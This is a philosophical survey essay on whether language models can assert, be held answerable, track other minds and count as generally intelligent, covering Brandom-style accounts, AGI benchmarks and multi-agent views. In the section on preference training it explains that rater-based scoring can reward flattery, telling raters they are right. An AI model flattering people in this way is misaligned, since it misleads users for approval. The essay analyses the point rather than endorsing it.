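*LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* reaches a similar conclusion using Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule and behaving in a way that happens to fit it. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, summarises and extends the argument. Behaviour can be regular without being correct, as when someone always writes "could of" for "could have". A model, the argument goes, learns which words tend to follow which, so its outputs fit the patterns of good inference, but it has no sense that anyone ought to follow those patterns. A child, by contrast, learns from people who treat her as committed to what she says and expect her to correct her mistakes.

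Chatbots give reasons, respond to challenges and retract claims, but Sambrotta classes all this as simulated assertion and calls the results "degenerate speech acts". Sambrotta also rejects two compromises. The first is that a chatbot speaks on somebody's behalf, as a press officer does, but usually no identifiable person vouches for a given sentence. The second is that a chatbot is partway to asserting, like a toddler. Sambrotta replies that a toddler has begun to respond to the norms of inference, while a model responds only to the statistics of words.

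This account of training describes text prediction, but it fits less well with the later stages, in which developers reward a model for a correct proof or a working program, however unlikely the wording. The theory also has an internal problem. In an earlier article, *If God Looked Into AIs, Would He Be Able To See There...*, Sambrotta (2023) repeats Wittgenstein's point that following a rule can't consist in consulting an inner statement of it, because you would need another rule for consulting that statement, and so on. Whether someone follows a rule therefore doesn't depend on what is inside them. But then the probabilities inside a model can't show that it fails to follow rules, just as the neurons inside Priya can't show that she follows them.

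Fenoglio avoids the problem with an argument that doesn't depend on what happens inside the machine. When people talk with a model, Fenoglio argues, only the people enforce correctness and are accountable, and an output has practical standing only if people take it up. All this would remain true however capable the model became. Fenoglio therefore regards talk of artificial general intelligence as a category mistake that projects onto the machine something that exists only in human practice. More powerful models only make the mistake more dangerous. Even a model that reported accurately on its own inner states would fail the test, which is "not behavioral but positional".

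The uptake condition is the hardest to accept in the case of agents. An agent that pays an invoice has moved the money whether or not anybody reads about it. Fenoglio could answer that the transfer counts as a payment only because people run banks and enforce debts, but that is equally true of transfers people make.

Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, applied Brandom's scorekeeping to an actual model. In November 2025 Muhammad asked Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. It opposed a ban, partly because, it said, such companions can provide "genuine comfort". When asked to reconsider in harsher terms, such as "commodification of intimacy", it called for stricter regulation but still opposed a ban. Muhammad then stipulated that long-term studies had found that the companions make users more withdrawn and harm their mental health.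 The model agreed that this would contradict its earlier claim and make a ban easier to defend, but it kept writing "if the data showed" and never took back the claim about comfort. Muhammad concludes that the model described revising its position but didn't revise it.

This was one exchange with a model that is now old, and the model's caution seems reasonable. The model had only Muhammad's account of the studies, and Priya didn't concede until she had tried the magnet herself.

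A newer model might well withdraw the claim cleanly, and how reliably models do so can be measured. It is harder to say what a clean withdrawal would prove. If the test is how a model behaves, further training could help it pass. But Fenoglio says the test is the model's position, and if that is right, no experiment of this kind, including Muhammad's, can count for or against a model.

### Wanting to tell somebody something

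Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, approaches assertion through motives. He borrows a deliberately low bar for having a mind from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that a system has a belief if treating it as having that belief lets you predict its behaviour in ways you otherwise couldn't. Frankish asked ChatGPT 3.5, a very old model, where the novelist Balzac got married. It answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine, and went on to say that Balzac was not in Rome that day, that the bride was in Berdychiv too, and that a fan called Sally who wanted to see the town where he married should go to Berdychiv. Frankish thinks it fair to say that the model believed Balzac married there.

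Frankish credits a model with only one desire, to play what he calls the chat game. The game has one player, who receives text from an unknown source and has to produce the sort of reply that a cooperative person would give. People inform and warn one another because they are social creatures who need cooperation, but a model needs nothing. On his view, it is only making moves in its game and does not advise or apologise, just as a chess computer does not wage war. He calls it "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that it has many beliefs and almost no desires. He expects an AGI to be different, since he assumes that it could communicate in a genuinely cooperative way.

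One could object that people, too, are only playing the chat game. Frankish answers that people's words are connected to everything else they do, and that one desire wouldn't predict all of it. This is a good answer, but it also supports the case that agents have desires beyond playing the chat game. We can better predict what the timber-buying agent will write next if we suppose that it wants cheap timber. The agent has no needs, but neither does the chess computer, and Frankish is willing to say that the chess computer wants to play chess. His conclusion holds for chatbots of the kind he tested, but probably not for agents.

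Almotahari (2025) bases the argument of *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* on what speakers owe each other. Almotahari uses the word "assertion" only for passing on knowledge by giving one's word as part of a joint inquiry. To cooperate in this way, a speaker needs *discursive respect*, a disposition to take proper account of what the other person is trying to find out and to act on it. Anyone who receives this respect in a joint project owes it in return, because accepting the benefit and giving nothing back is "mooching". So if a chatbot had discursive respect for you, you would owe it the same.

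If you walk away while someone is in the middle of a sentence, you owe them an explanation or an apology, much as José owes Marta one when he stops on the way to the bank, but you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the tab while it is answering. Almotahari concludes that present models lack discursive respect and therefore can't make assertions.

The argument also extends to understanding. Someone who could sort final chess positions into wins and draws, but didn't know that players try to win, would not fully understand winning. Likewise, Almotahari suggests, understanding what it is for an English sentence to be true includes knowing how to aim at truth for a listener's sake. If models can't do that, it is doubtful that they know what English sentences mean. Almotahari offers this as a challenge rather than a proof.

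You can close the tab on a chatbot without wronging it. Almotahari's explanation is that a chatbot lacks the vulnerability of a person, who may feel small if you walk out. Yet a system could reliably work out what you need to know, and tell you the truth about it, without minding when you leave. Almotahari would deny that this is respect, because it puts you under no obligation. That may be right, but then "respect" includes a moral standing as well as a way of behaving, and the closed tab is evidence only about the standing. Almotahari also accepts that reliable outputs, such as a clock's readings or macaques' calls, can pass on knowledge without respect.

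### If a system can play, is it playing?

Brandom's theory has also attracted people who want to include machines in the space of reasons. In *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, Marchettoni (2025) uses it to argue that a machine belongs there as long as it can offer reasons and ask others for theirs, even if its neural network is extremely complex.

The theory suits language models unusually well in one way. If the meaning of "copper" lies in what follows from calling something copper, then critics' frequent complaint that a model has never seen or touched copper matters less, because written text is full of such inferences. Almotahari reports that Piantadosi and Hill defended models' grasp of meaning on these grounds in 2022. Sambrotta answers that meaning depends on the norms governing inferences and that a disposition to make the right ones is not enough, though both sides can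 quote Brandom in support.

Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, thinks much of this dispute comes from people's different theories of meaning. Followers of Grice require a speaker to have intentions about the hearer, so they rule models out immediately. Other theories require words to have causal links to things, or the speaker's inner states to have a biological function given by evolution. Philosophers disagree about whether models could inherit the causal links from the people who wrote their training text, and whether a designer's purpose could replace an evolved function. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, likewise trace disputes about models to deep disagreements about language and cognition.

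Leighton proposes to start from what all these theories have in common, which is that speakers respond to each other in context, repair misunderstandings and correct mistakes. If you ask a model what Paris is known for and then explain that you meant Paris, Texas, it apologises and tells you about the replica Eiffel Tower with a cowboy hat. Leighton calls this ability *norm-sensitivity* and says that models have it but lack *norm-responsibility*, which is recognising a claim as your own and as binding on you. For example, a model may admit that the capital of Australia is Canberra, not Sydney, and then say Sydney again in the next conversation.

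This is a useful distinction, but Leighton makes two claims about it that are hard to combine. The first is that better training will not close the gap, because the difference between a tool and a responsible agent is conceptual. The second is that the analysis applies to current systems and not to everything engineers might build. Leighton also says that before a model's written-out reasoning could count as responsible, the model would have to identify earlier reasoning as its own, let it constrain later answers, and reconcile any conflict between them. Saved notes don't achieve this by themselves, since a model can retrieve a claim without being constrained by it. But an observer could check for most of these abilities, and developers could train for them.

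### Whether people could grant the status

If standing comes from the way people treat one another, people could in principle extend it to machines. Brandom's model of how a community settles its norms is the common law, in which a judge decides a case and later judges uphold or overturn the decision. Sparrow and Flenady use this model to explain how a community decides who may vouch for a machine. They don't consider letting the machine vouch for itself, because they have already ruled that out by appealing to remorse and bodies. The common-law model doesn't require that appeal, which is their own.

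Recognition has to be mutual, though, so declaring something answerable isn't enough. Priya's commitments bind her partly because she accepts Tom's right to challenge her. If a town council declared its clock answerable for running late, nothing would change, because the clock can neither accept a correction nor make one. Language models are a harder case, because they accept corrections and can point out that you have contradicted yourself.

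A company has no face and feels no remorse, yet investors hold it to its published accounts, so companies seem to be a precedent for making something other than a person answerable. But courts can fine a company's directors and shareholders can sack them, so the example may only show that people can organise on a large scale to vouch for something.

Sambrotta's 2023 article gives two answers to the question of how much punishment matters. The first is that praise and blame regulate what others do, and that a responsible system must be able to learn from its mistakes when people sanction them. The second is that today's machines can't be responsible because they can't appreciate a punishment as a punishment. If blame is meant to change behaviour, retraining a model can do that without any suffering. Anyone who thinks the suffering itself is essential needs to explain why it should affect what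 a sentence means.

A dying woman who tells her family where she has buried some money has certainly told them something, even though nobody can do anything to her if she is lying. A follower of Brandom can reply that her last words count as an assertion because people held her to her word all her life. This is a good reply, but it implies that a speaker need not be punishable at the time. A history of being held to account would be enough, and an agent that kept its memory and its record for long enough might come to have one.

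The mildest sanction is that people stop believing you. They already stop believing unreliable models, just as they stop believing unreliable thermometers. With a speaker, they can also raise an objection and expect her to deal with it. People do raise objections with models and often get a sensible answer, but they can't yet count on that answer to hold in the next conversation.

### What a system without the status would fail at

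If a capable model with a camera took Priya's place and Tom held the magnet, the model would identify the pipe as copper, cite its colour, withdraw the claim when the magnet stuck, and warn him that the price would be lower. Tom would learn as much as he did from Priya, and the dealer would pay him the same amount. If the model missed the coating and Tom lost money, he would have nobody in the cellar to blame. That would matter to Tom, but it wouldn't make the model any worse at identifying pipes.

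Defenders of the status claim mostly accept this. Sparrow and Flenady allow that a machine's outputs may track the facts, and Fenoglio takes no side in the engineering debate about what AI systems should become. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*, make an even bolder claim based on a rival theory, on which meaning depends on speakers' intentions. They still describe the outputs as informative and unquestionably useful, so text can evidently be useful without having meaning in their sense.

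So the argument needs a further premise to show any limit on what models can do. One candidate is that having this status is part of certain tasks, such as testifying under oath or signing as the author of a paper. Sambrotta reports that the journal *Nature* and two publishing-standards bodies opposed listing ChatGPT as an author because it "cannot take responsibility", even if AI can make real contributions to science. The premise is true of authorship, but it does not apply to the research itself, and a person can sign the paper.

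Another possibility is that a system reasons worse when nobody holds it accountable. This is plausible for people, who tend to check their work more carefully when they will be blamed for mistakes. Brandom's theory doesn't establish whether it is true of models, which is an empirical question.

The most ambitious premise is that a system that isn't answerable to others has no concepts, and therefore can't reason its way to anything new. AI agents have found computer-checked proofs that were not in the literature, which is strong evidence against this. Either those agents acquired concepts without being answerable to anyone, or they did original mathematics without concepts.

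The status claim may still affect how people use these systems. A program can check every step of a proof, so whoever vouches for the proof needs only to trust the program. Most medical diagnoses and legal opinions can't be checked this way, so the person who has to answer for one may be unable to verify it. Sparrow and Flenady doubt that it is just to hold that person responsible. As models take on harder work, fewer people will be able to vouch for it.

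## The view that social ability is one more skill, which models are acquiring

Functionalists hold that a mental state or ability is whatever does a certain job, so anything that did the whole job of understanding a person would understand that person, whether it ran on neurons or chips. If they are right, developers can measure and train social ability in models, as they do with mathematical ability, and experiments will show how much progress they have made.

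In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that AGI had already arrived. The philosophy news site Daily Nous published extracts and a long discussion in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Chen and colleagues use a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains that they require breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within each. They don't require perfection or mastery of every field, since no person has either, and they don't require a machine to work the way a brain does.

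Chen and colleagues sort the evidence for general intelligence into three tiers. The lowest, the Turing-test level, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level requires gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people ever make. They judged that the best models had reached the expert level, and added that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. For the lowest tier, Johnson mentions a Turing test from March 2025 in which judges identified GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real people.

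These tiers include social ability mainly as conversation. A system could reach the expert level as Johnson describes it without anyone checking whether it can tell what a negotiator wants.

The article does contain an answer to the developmental claim. Critics often object that models need far more examples than children do. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach mastery plays as well as one who took a single year. Elisa Freschi, commenting on Daily Nous, thinks the gap in data is so large that babies and models must learn differently, with the baby recognising a pattern and the model relying on sheer volume. Freschi may be right about how they learn, but the slower chess master still plays just as well. To sustain the objection, critics need to identify a task that models do worse because of how they learn.

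### The Oracle of Delphi

Chen and colleagues concede that models don't form their own goals, and that even coding agents typically act only when a user sets them a task. But they write that "intelligence does not require autonomy". They compare a model to the Oracle of Delphi, which they treat as a system that answers accurately when asked and otherwise does nothing. In their view, autonomy matters for moral responsibility but isn't part of intelligence. Fenoglio could accept almost none of this, because it separates being intelligent from being answerable for a claim.

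Will Conner, another commenter, finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must carry knowledge from one domain to another, form new goals in new situations, and pursue them adaptively. Conner says the article needed to argue against this view and barely did, but doesn't claim to prove the view.

Conner's point is stronger when applied to social life. The oracle could have an excellent theory of mind and tell you where Sally will look and why Marta is annoyed. But if José can't make the walk to the bank, he ought to ring Marta without being prompted. A system that acts only on request could explain that José should call Marta, but in his place it would never call her. Developers can give an agent a standing instruction to make such calls, so this limit need not be permanent. The agent would then have a little of the initiative that Chen and colleagues say intelligence does not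 require.

Daniel Story noticed a related problem. The article defines general intelligence by what humans can do, but it also says that critics who insist on tasks requiring a body show an anthropocentric bias. If human tasks set the standard, anyone who excludes some of them needs to give a reason, whether the task is riding a bicycle or keeping appointments.

### Imitation fruit

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to judging intelligence by results at all. In principle, a look-up table with a stored reply to every possible conversation could do anything a person can do through a keyboard, and nobody would call it intelligent. Nobody could build such a table, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 strings of 100 words, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Maudlin considers the size irrelevant, because the example still shows that good output and intelligence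 are different things.

It does show that, but size matters for language models too. A model stores vastly fewer numbers than there are possible conversations, so it can't hold a reply to each and has to handle new questions some other way. The dispute is over whether that other way counts as understanding.

Maudlin's better argument is that when we infer intelligence from what a person does, we also know that the person has a human brain and isn't using a phone. You can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but a glance is no longer enough once you know that many people have been making things that only look like fruit. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, similarly argues that it is circular to judge whether models think by the outward signs of thought, because engineers design models to produce those signs.

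The way to check whether a model is only imitating consideration is to test it in new situations. A developer who trains a model to sound considerate may not have thought of every situation that calls for consideration. The model's behaviour in a truly new one was not simply trained in, so it is evidence of whether the model has the ability.

Salvaggio grants that in some work, such as coding, there is little difference between doing a thing and behaving as if you could do it, because code either runs or it doesn't. Success at consolation is harder to judge, because a lonely user may feel consoled by a chatbot while growing more isolated. The user would say that the chatbot works, and a therapist might disagree. Somebody has to decide which of them is right before anyone can train a model to console people.

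Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026), accuse Chen and colleagues of changing what AGI means. They argue that the term used to mean flexible competence that holds up in unfamiliar situations, and that high scores on well-known tests don't establish such competence. They recall an experiment in which pigeons learned to distinguish photographs with people in them from those without. The pigeons could also sort photographs they had never seen, but that did not make them flexible reasoners.

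The three critics' most useful evidence comes from a comparison in which people and models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. Their final verdicts often matched, but when the evidence was mixed or thin, people frequently lowered their confidence or declined to judge, while models tended to give confident verdicts even when the material made the uncertainty clear. The critics infer that the underlying processes differ. But this is also a difference in behavior, so functionalists can count it against the models without examining those processes, and developers can try to train it away.

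They wrote that models struggle with long-horizon reasoning and that the proofs models had found mostly recombined existing techniques. The autumn's proofs about the Navier–Stokes equations and the Unique Games Conjecture are strong evidence against both claims. But these proofs don't address the demand for reliability in unfamiliar situations, which is hard to meet in social life because two quarrels are rarely quite the same.

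### How a model could learn what Sally believes

The Sally-Anne story shows how a program might pick up social ability from predicting words. Suppose the training text contains two versions of the story, equally often. In one, Sally is out when Anne moves the marble, and the text continues "Sally looks for her marble in the basket". In the other, Sally watches Anne move it, and the last word is "box" instead. The table compares three networks by their penalty, −log *p* for the right word. All the probabilities are invented.

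| Network | Sally is out: *p* of "basket" | Penalty | Sally watches: *p* of "box" | Penalty | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recites the famous version | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.1 | 2.30 | 1.20 |
| Hedges | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Tracks what Sally saw | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

After each story, training adjusts the weights to raise the score of the right word, with a push proportional to 1 − *p*. The network that repeats the famous version gets a push of 0.1 towards "basket" when Sally is out, but 0.9 towards "box" when she watches. If it treats the two stories alike internally, these opposing pushes balance once it gives each word a probability of 0.5, and it stays there with an average penalty of 0.69. It can do better only by distinguishing the stories internally by whether Sally saw the marble move.

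Choosing "box" whenever the word "watches" appears would also help, but that rule fails in a story where Sally watches television while Anne moves the marble in the next room. A rule based on Sally's absence fails when a neighbour phones to tell her about the move. Novels, court reports and family letters contain many such variations. Each rule incurs a heavy penalty on some of them, while a network that keeps track of who knows what does well on all of them.

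Training puts less pressure on a network to keep track when one version of the story dominates. If nine stories in ten are of the familiar kind, a network that always gives "basket" a probability of 0.9 has an average penalty of 0.33. Learning to track Sally would reduce that penalty by 0.22, compared with 0.59 for the hedging network in the even mixture. This may be part of why models gave the stock Monty Hall answer to the survivors of an apocalypse.

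Training a language model to predict text rewards it for tracking beliefs, but doesn't guarantee that it learns to track them. Only tests on real models can show whether they do.

Prediction alone also gives a model no particular manners. A network that predicts well can continue the speech of a kind doctor or of a con man, depending on how the text begins. Training on preferences favours some of these characters over others. Suppose a user writes, "My dog died this morning. What do I do with her leftover pills?" Answer A explains how to dispose of them safely. Answer B says the same after one sentence of sympathy, and most raters prefer it. In the usual method, the second network gives each answer a score *s*, and the probability that a rater prefers B is

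P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*_B − *s*_A)).

If answer B scores one point more than answer A, the network predicts that 73% of raters will prefer B. With a two-point lead, it predicts 88%. Developers fit the scores to the raters' actual choices, then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

When raters score a model across thousands of different conversations, it helps the model to work out what the person asking wants, already knows and would rather not hear. Text prediction had already rewarded it for tracking the minds of characters, and this training extends that to its reader. The same incentive can also encourage flattery, because raters like to hear that they are right, and a model that reads them well can earn a high score by telling them so.

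### "It's only predicting the next word"

Many people accept all this but still deny that the result could be theory of mind, since the model is only predicting words. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) reply in *Deflating Deflationism* that such an argument must meet two conditions. First, explaining the model's behavior by prediction must compete with explaining it by mental abilities, and usually it doesn't. Priya said "copper" both because certain neurons fired and because she believed the pipe was copper. Likewise, predicting the word after "Socrates is a man, all men are mortal, therefore Socrates is" *is* a logic problem, so a network might solve it by learning some logic.

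Second, the explanation in terms of prediction has to be the better one. "It predicts the next word" fits every possible output, so it doesn't help us guess what a model will get right. If we suppose that a model passes the Sally-Anne test because it has theory of mind, we can expect it to do well at other tasks that need theory of mind, and that expectation could turn out to be wrong. Grzankowski and colleagues allow that debunking works better in other cases. When a model reports having feelings, the many human reports of feelings in its training text may well fully explain why it does so.

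Critics have found that some models pass one false-belief test but fail a slightly altered version. Grzankowski and colleagues agree that such failures should lower our confidence, but point out that people make similar mistakes. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people readily answer "two", although it was Noah's Ark. Models have made a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon refuses to operate on the injured boy, saying "that boy is my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, and models still gave it when the story made clear that the surgeon was a man.

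People make such slips too, so one slip doesn't prove a lack of understanding. But people may not make them as often as models do, and in Collins and Thorne's Monty Hall experiment they made far fewer.

Emily Bender and colleagues, whom Grzankowski and colleagues quote, make a different argument, based on how models are trained. They argue that a model's text can't be based on any picture of what its reader is thinking, because the training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. Like the developmental claim, this argument also needs the premise that the ability can't be acquired in any other way.

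How much a system's inner workings matter may depend on the concept. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) distinguishes "deep" concepts, which are sensitive to how a system works inside, from "shallow" ones such as belief and desire, which are much less so. Theory of mind is fairly shallow if it means only predicting what people will do. The stricter definition in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* is deeper, so good test results are weaker evidence that a model meets it.

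### People as pattern completers

Perhaps the critics overestimate what human social ability involves. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) model people as if they had a language model in the brain. To decide how to act, a person in effect answers three questions, which the paper takes from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen: What sort of situation am I in? What sort of person am I? What do people like me do in situations like this one? The inner model predicts the answer to the last question, and the person acts on that prediction.

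In the paper's example, Alice decides what to eat without ever adding up rewards. She is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana on the table. The most likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, the most likely continuation is that she eats the banana. She would also eat the banana if she remembered a general ban on apples, but the ban would affect what she did with other apples too. If she recalls the ban often enough, it passes from her memory into the inner model, and from then on she avoids apples without thinking about it.

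On this theory, a norm is behaviour that a community encourages through conventional patterns of approval and disapproval. Most norm-following is automatic and takes little theory of mind. People speak more quietly indoors, for example, without working out what anyone else is thinking. Unfamiliar situations take more thought. Leibo and colleagues use the philosopher Peter Railton's story of Martha, who gets stuck overnight in Dallas and rings an old college friend there without hesitating. Had she been stuck in Tokyo, she would have worried about ringing Kisho, another college friend, because she wouldn't know how he might take an unexpected call. If this is right, a model could have good manners and a poor theory of mind, and its politeness would be weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar situation like Martha's in Tokyo.

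The theory weakens Sambrotta's contrast between a child who follows norms and a model that merely fits their pattern, because under the theory the child is mostly fitting the pattern too. But Leibo and colleagues explicitly offer it as a useful way to model people, not as a description of how people really are, so it can't prove Sambrotta wrong about children.

It also partly supports the critics. Alice's habits come from her own experience, which keeps changing her inner model, whereas a language model's weights generally stay fixed while people use it. Leibo and colleagues think AI systems already use language and reason well enough to meet one traditional test of personhood. But they agree with followers of Brandom that belonging to a community depends partly on recognition by its members, so whether AI systems belong is partly up to us.

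### How two measures of AGI count social ability

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, set out Google DeepMind's scheme for comparing AI systems with people. It has ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the building blocks. Social cognition has three parts:

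- **Social perception** is interpreting cues such as facial expressions, tone of voice and body language.
- **Theory of mind** is reasoning about what others believe, want, feel, intend and expect.
- **Social skills** are recognising and acting on social norms, and they include cooperation, negotiation, deception and persuasion.

Burnell and colleagues note that deception and persuasion could count as harmful capabilities, depending on the context. They measure what a system can do, not how it does it, which applies the functionalist position to testing. They would set the human baseline by giving the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A system's score on a faculty is the percentage of these people it outperforms. A system that scores below the median on any faculty has a significant weakness,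 and a system that lags behind people on any of the ten faculties, including social cognition, can't match the generality of human intelligence.

This makes social ability a requirement for AGI, though Burnell and colleagues call the choice of faculties a hypothesis and say research still has to show how each faculty affects performance in real work. They also found large gaps in existing tests of social cognition and are working with academics on new tests whose questions stay private.

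The scheme covers theory of mind well. It includes part of epistemic responsibility under metacognition, where a system has to judge how confident to be, notice its errors and identify where information came from. It covers shared commitment less well, because it defines cooperation as the ability to work with others towards common goals, and Jack and Sue could do that before either had any right to call the other back. Burnell and colleagues also separate what a system can do from what it tends to do, and the ten faculties cover only the former. A system that could keep its promises but routinely broke them could therefore score highly on social cognition.

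*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives social ability much less weight. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, it adapts the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built by analysing which test results rise and fall together. Ten broad abilities count for 10% each, and a total of 100% means AGI. Theory of mind is one part of on-the-spot reasoning and contributes 2%, the same as geometry. One sample question asks whether Mary, who picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket and walks to the till, is likely to know that the crisps inside are mouldy.

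Under this definition, which Marcus co-wrote, GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0 out of 2 on theory of mind and 27% overall, while GPT-5, from 2025, scored 2 out of 2 and 57% overall. GPT-5's biggest weakness was long-term memory storage, where it scored 0 out of 10. That category includes remembering a user's corrections and applying them later without a reminder. A model that concedes that the capital of Australia is Canberra but says Sydney again the next day fails at this, so a social failing can be scored as a failure of memory.

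*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) leaves open whether the adapted questions measure the same property in machines as in people, which casts doubt on the whole approach. Psychologists can use a short test because human abilities tend to go together, so someone who understands Mary's position can probably also follow a disagreement between colleagues. Researchers can't assume that a model's abilities go together in the same way. A perfect score on questions like the one about Mary shows only that the model can answer such questions, and researchers have to check separately how far the ability extends.

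### Training social reasoning directly

A team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences has tried to train social ability in language models. According to a Chinese news report, *社会智能补上AGI第三极 理解人心的新路径* (2026), the team wants to find out whether engineers can measure, train and improve social intelligence as they do language understanding and coding. *ZenGen* (2026) describes the team's models, which the news report calls Zing, and its test, SoMBench.

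SoMBench has 3,481 questions about 284 scenarios. The questions cover mental states, dealing with other people, and norms, with tasks that range from detecting lies to predicting how a conflict will escalate. Some questions put the model in a character's place and others make it an observer, which can reveal whether it uses information that the character doesn't have. The best of 20 models, Claude Opus 4.8, got 72% right, and the weakest, a small Qwen model, got 43%. On average, the models did worst at noticing inconsistent beliefs, getting 41% right.

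These scores are low partly because the team rewrote its questions to be harder and used models to select those that most strained the ability being tested, so 72% alone doesn't mean that people would do better. The team also reports that models averaged 94% when they had to pick one answer and 56% when several could be right, and suggests that models spot one salient social cue but lose track of the rest. That explanation is plausible, but the reported figures are not quite consistent. Weighted by the number of questions, the averages for the four formats imply an overall average of about 69%, yet only three of the 20 models scored that high.

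The team started from Qwen models and trained them in rounds. In each round, it tested the current version, traced the mistakes to particular abilities, wrote or selected new examples that exercised those abilities, filtered them, and trained again. Early rounds covered basics such as who has which information, and later ones covered combinations of feelings, viewpoints and norms. The methods included imitation of good reasoning and reinforcement learning scored with a rubric. The models improved consistently on five tests of social cognition, and one with 27 billion parameters had the best average of all the models compared.

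The team also built Actio, software that gives a model help while it answers, such as a record of what each character believes or a relevant social rule, without changing the model's weights. With Actio, scores rose in 14 of 15 pairings of a model with a test.

These gains count against the premise that no further training could supply social abilities, at least when the ability is answering questions about social situations. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus would suspect teaching to the test, because developers often train models on synthetic examples that closely resemble the benchmarks. That suspicion is reasonable here, since the team generated examples to fix weaknesses that tests had exposed. The gains would be more convincing if the trained models also did better at a very different task, such as settling a dispute between two real customers.

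Models can also train on games, which a program can score. *AIT Academy* (2026) proposes a social deduction game in which nine agents try to work out one another's hidden identities. It uses two ideas to turn play into a training signal. The first is the psychologist Harold Kelley's theory of attribution, which explains behaviour by looking at how it varies. If Bob is the only one who accuses Carol, and he accuses everybody else too, the reason probably lies in Bob. The second is the Shapley value, from game theory, which credits each player with the average difference they make to the team's result, taken over every order in which the team could have formed. An agent can play such a game any number of times without a human judge, but it would mostly practise suspicion and get little practice at other social abilities, such as apologising.

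## The view that general intelligence arises from many interacting minds

Games with nine agents are a small example of a larger idea, that general intelligence arises from many minds interacting. Its supporters start from the fact, which few people dispute, that humans live in groups, learn from one another and pass on what they learn, so nobody has to work out farming or algebra from scratch. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, point out that primate intelligence grew with the size of the group, not with the difficulty of the habitat. Language then let knowledge accumulate over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy stored it outside individual minds. Evans et al. consider the Sumerian accounting system more intelligent than the scribe who used it, since he could keep grain accounts without understanding what they did for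 the economy.

Collins concludes from a similar history that a machine would have to join a human group. Others conclude that machines need a society of their own. A third group thinks a language model is something human society uses, like a library, and so is the wrong kind of thing to become generally intelligent. James Evans of the University of Chicago has co-written papers on both of the last two views, which suggests they are closer than they sound.

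### How rivals and neighbours keep learning going

In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024), Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues argue that AI will run short of new data. In the double-slit experiment, light passing through two narrow slits makes a pattern of stripes. An algorithm that had learned everything people knew before the experiment could not have predicted that pattern.

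An algorithm that acts can gather its own data, as in reinforcement learning. But in a small, unchanging world it soon finds something that works, repeats it and stops getting new data. Similarly, a language model that naively trains on its own writing loses rare material with each round. Designers can reward curiosity, but they still have to decide how much the algorithm should explore rather than use what it has learned, and where it should explore.

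Other agents can solve this problem because they keep changing the world. Each agent creates new problems for the rest by pursuing its own advantage, and their solutions create more problems. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues call this *compounding innovation* and describe several ways living things have produced it.

When many animals compete for the same food, those that find neglected food do better. Researchers have imitated this crowding by letting populations of agents grow or shrink with their success, which led the agents to abandon mediocre habits.

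In an arms race, faster cheetahs favour faster gazelles, which in turn favour still faster cheetahs. Game-playing programs often train against themselves to get the same effect. A beginner that trained against a grandmaster would never win, so it would never learn which of its moves were good. Against a copy of itself, it wins about half the time, and the copy improves along with it. But in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, this improvement eventually stops, and strong players cycle among a few strategies that beat one another, as in rock, paper, scissors.

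Unlike a race, a lasting relationship lets animals that recognise one another trade favours. Cheating then becomes worthwhile, which makes it useful to catch cheats, and then to cheat less obviously. One well-known hypothesis is that this pressure to predict others while staying unpredictable drove the evolution of intelligence. Neighbours can also copy one another's skills. But if inventing takes a lot of effort, individuals do better by copying, so fewer of them invent and eventually there is little new to copy.

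Finally, individuals can merge into larger units, as cells did when they formed bodies. The larger unit divides the labour and enforces cooperation among its members, but they tend to become simpler. Specialised castes of social insects, for example, have smaller brains. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues think that human culture has avoided this so far. Language lets people belong to several overlapping groups and move between them, while reputation, punishment and pay direct their competition towards things the group needs. A developer who wants a large team of agents to be easy to control has a reason to keep each agent narrow, but doing so may stop the team from producing new ideas.

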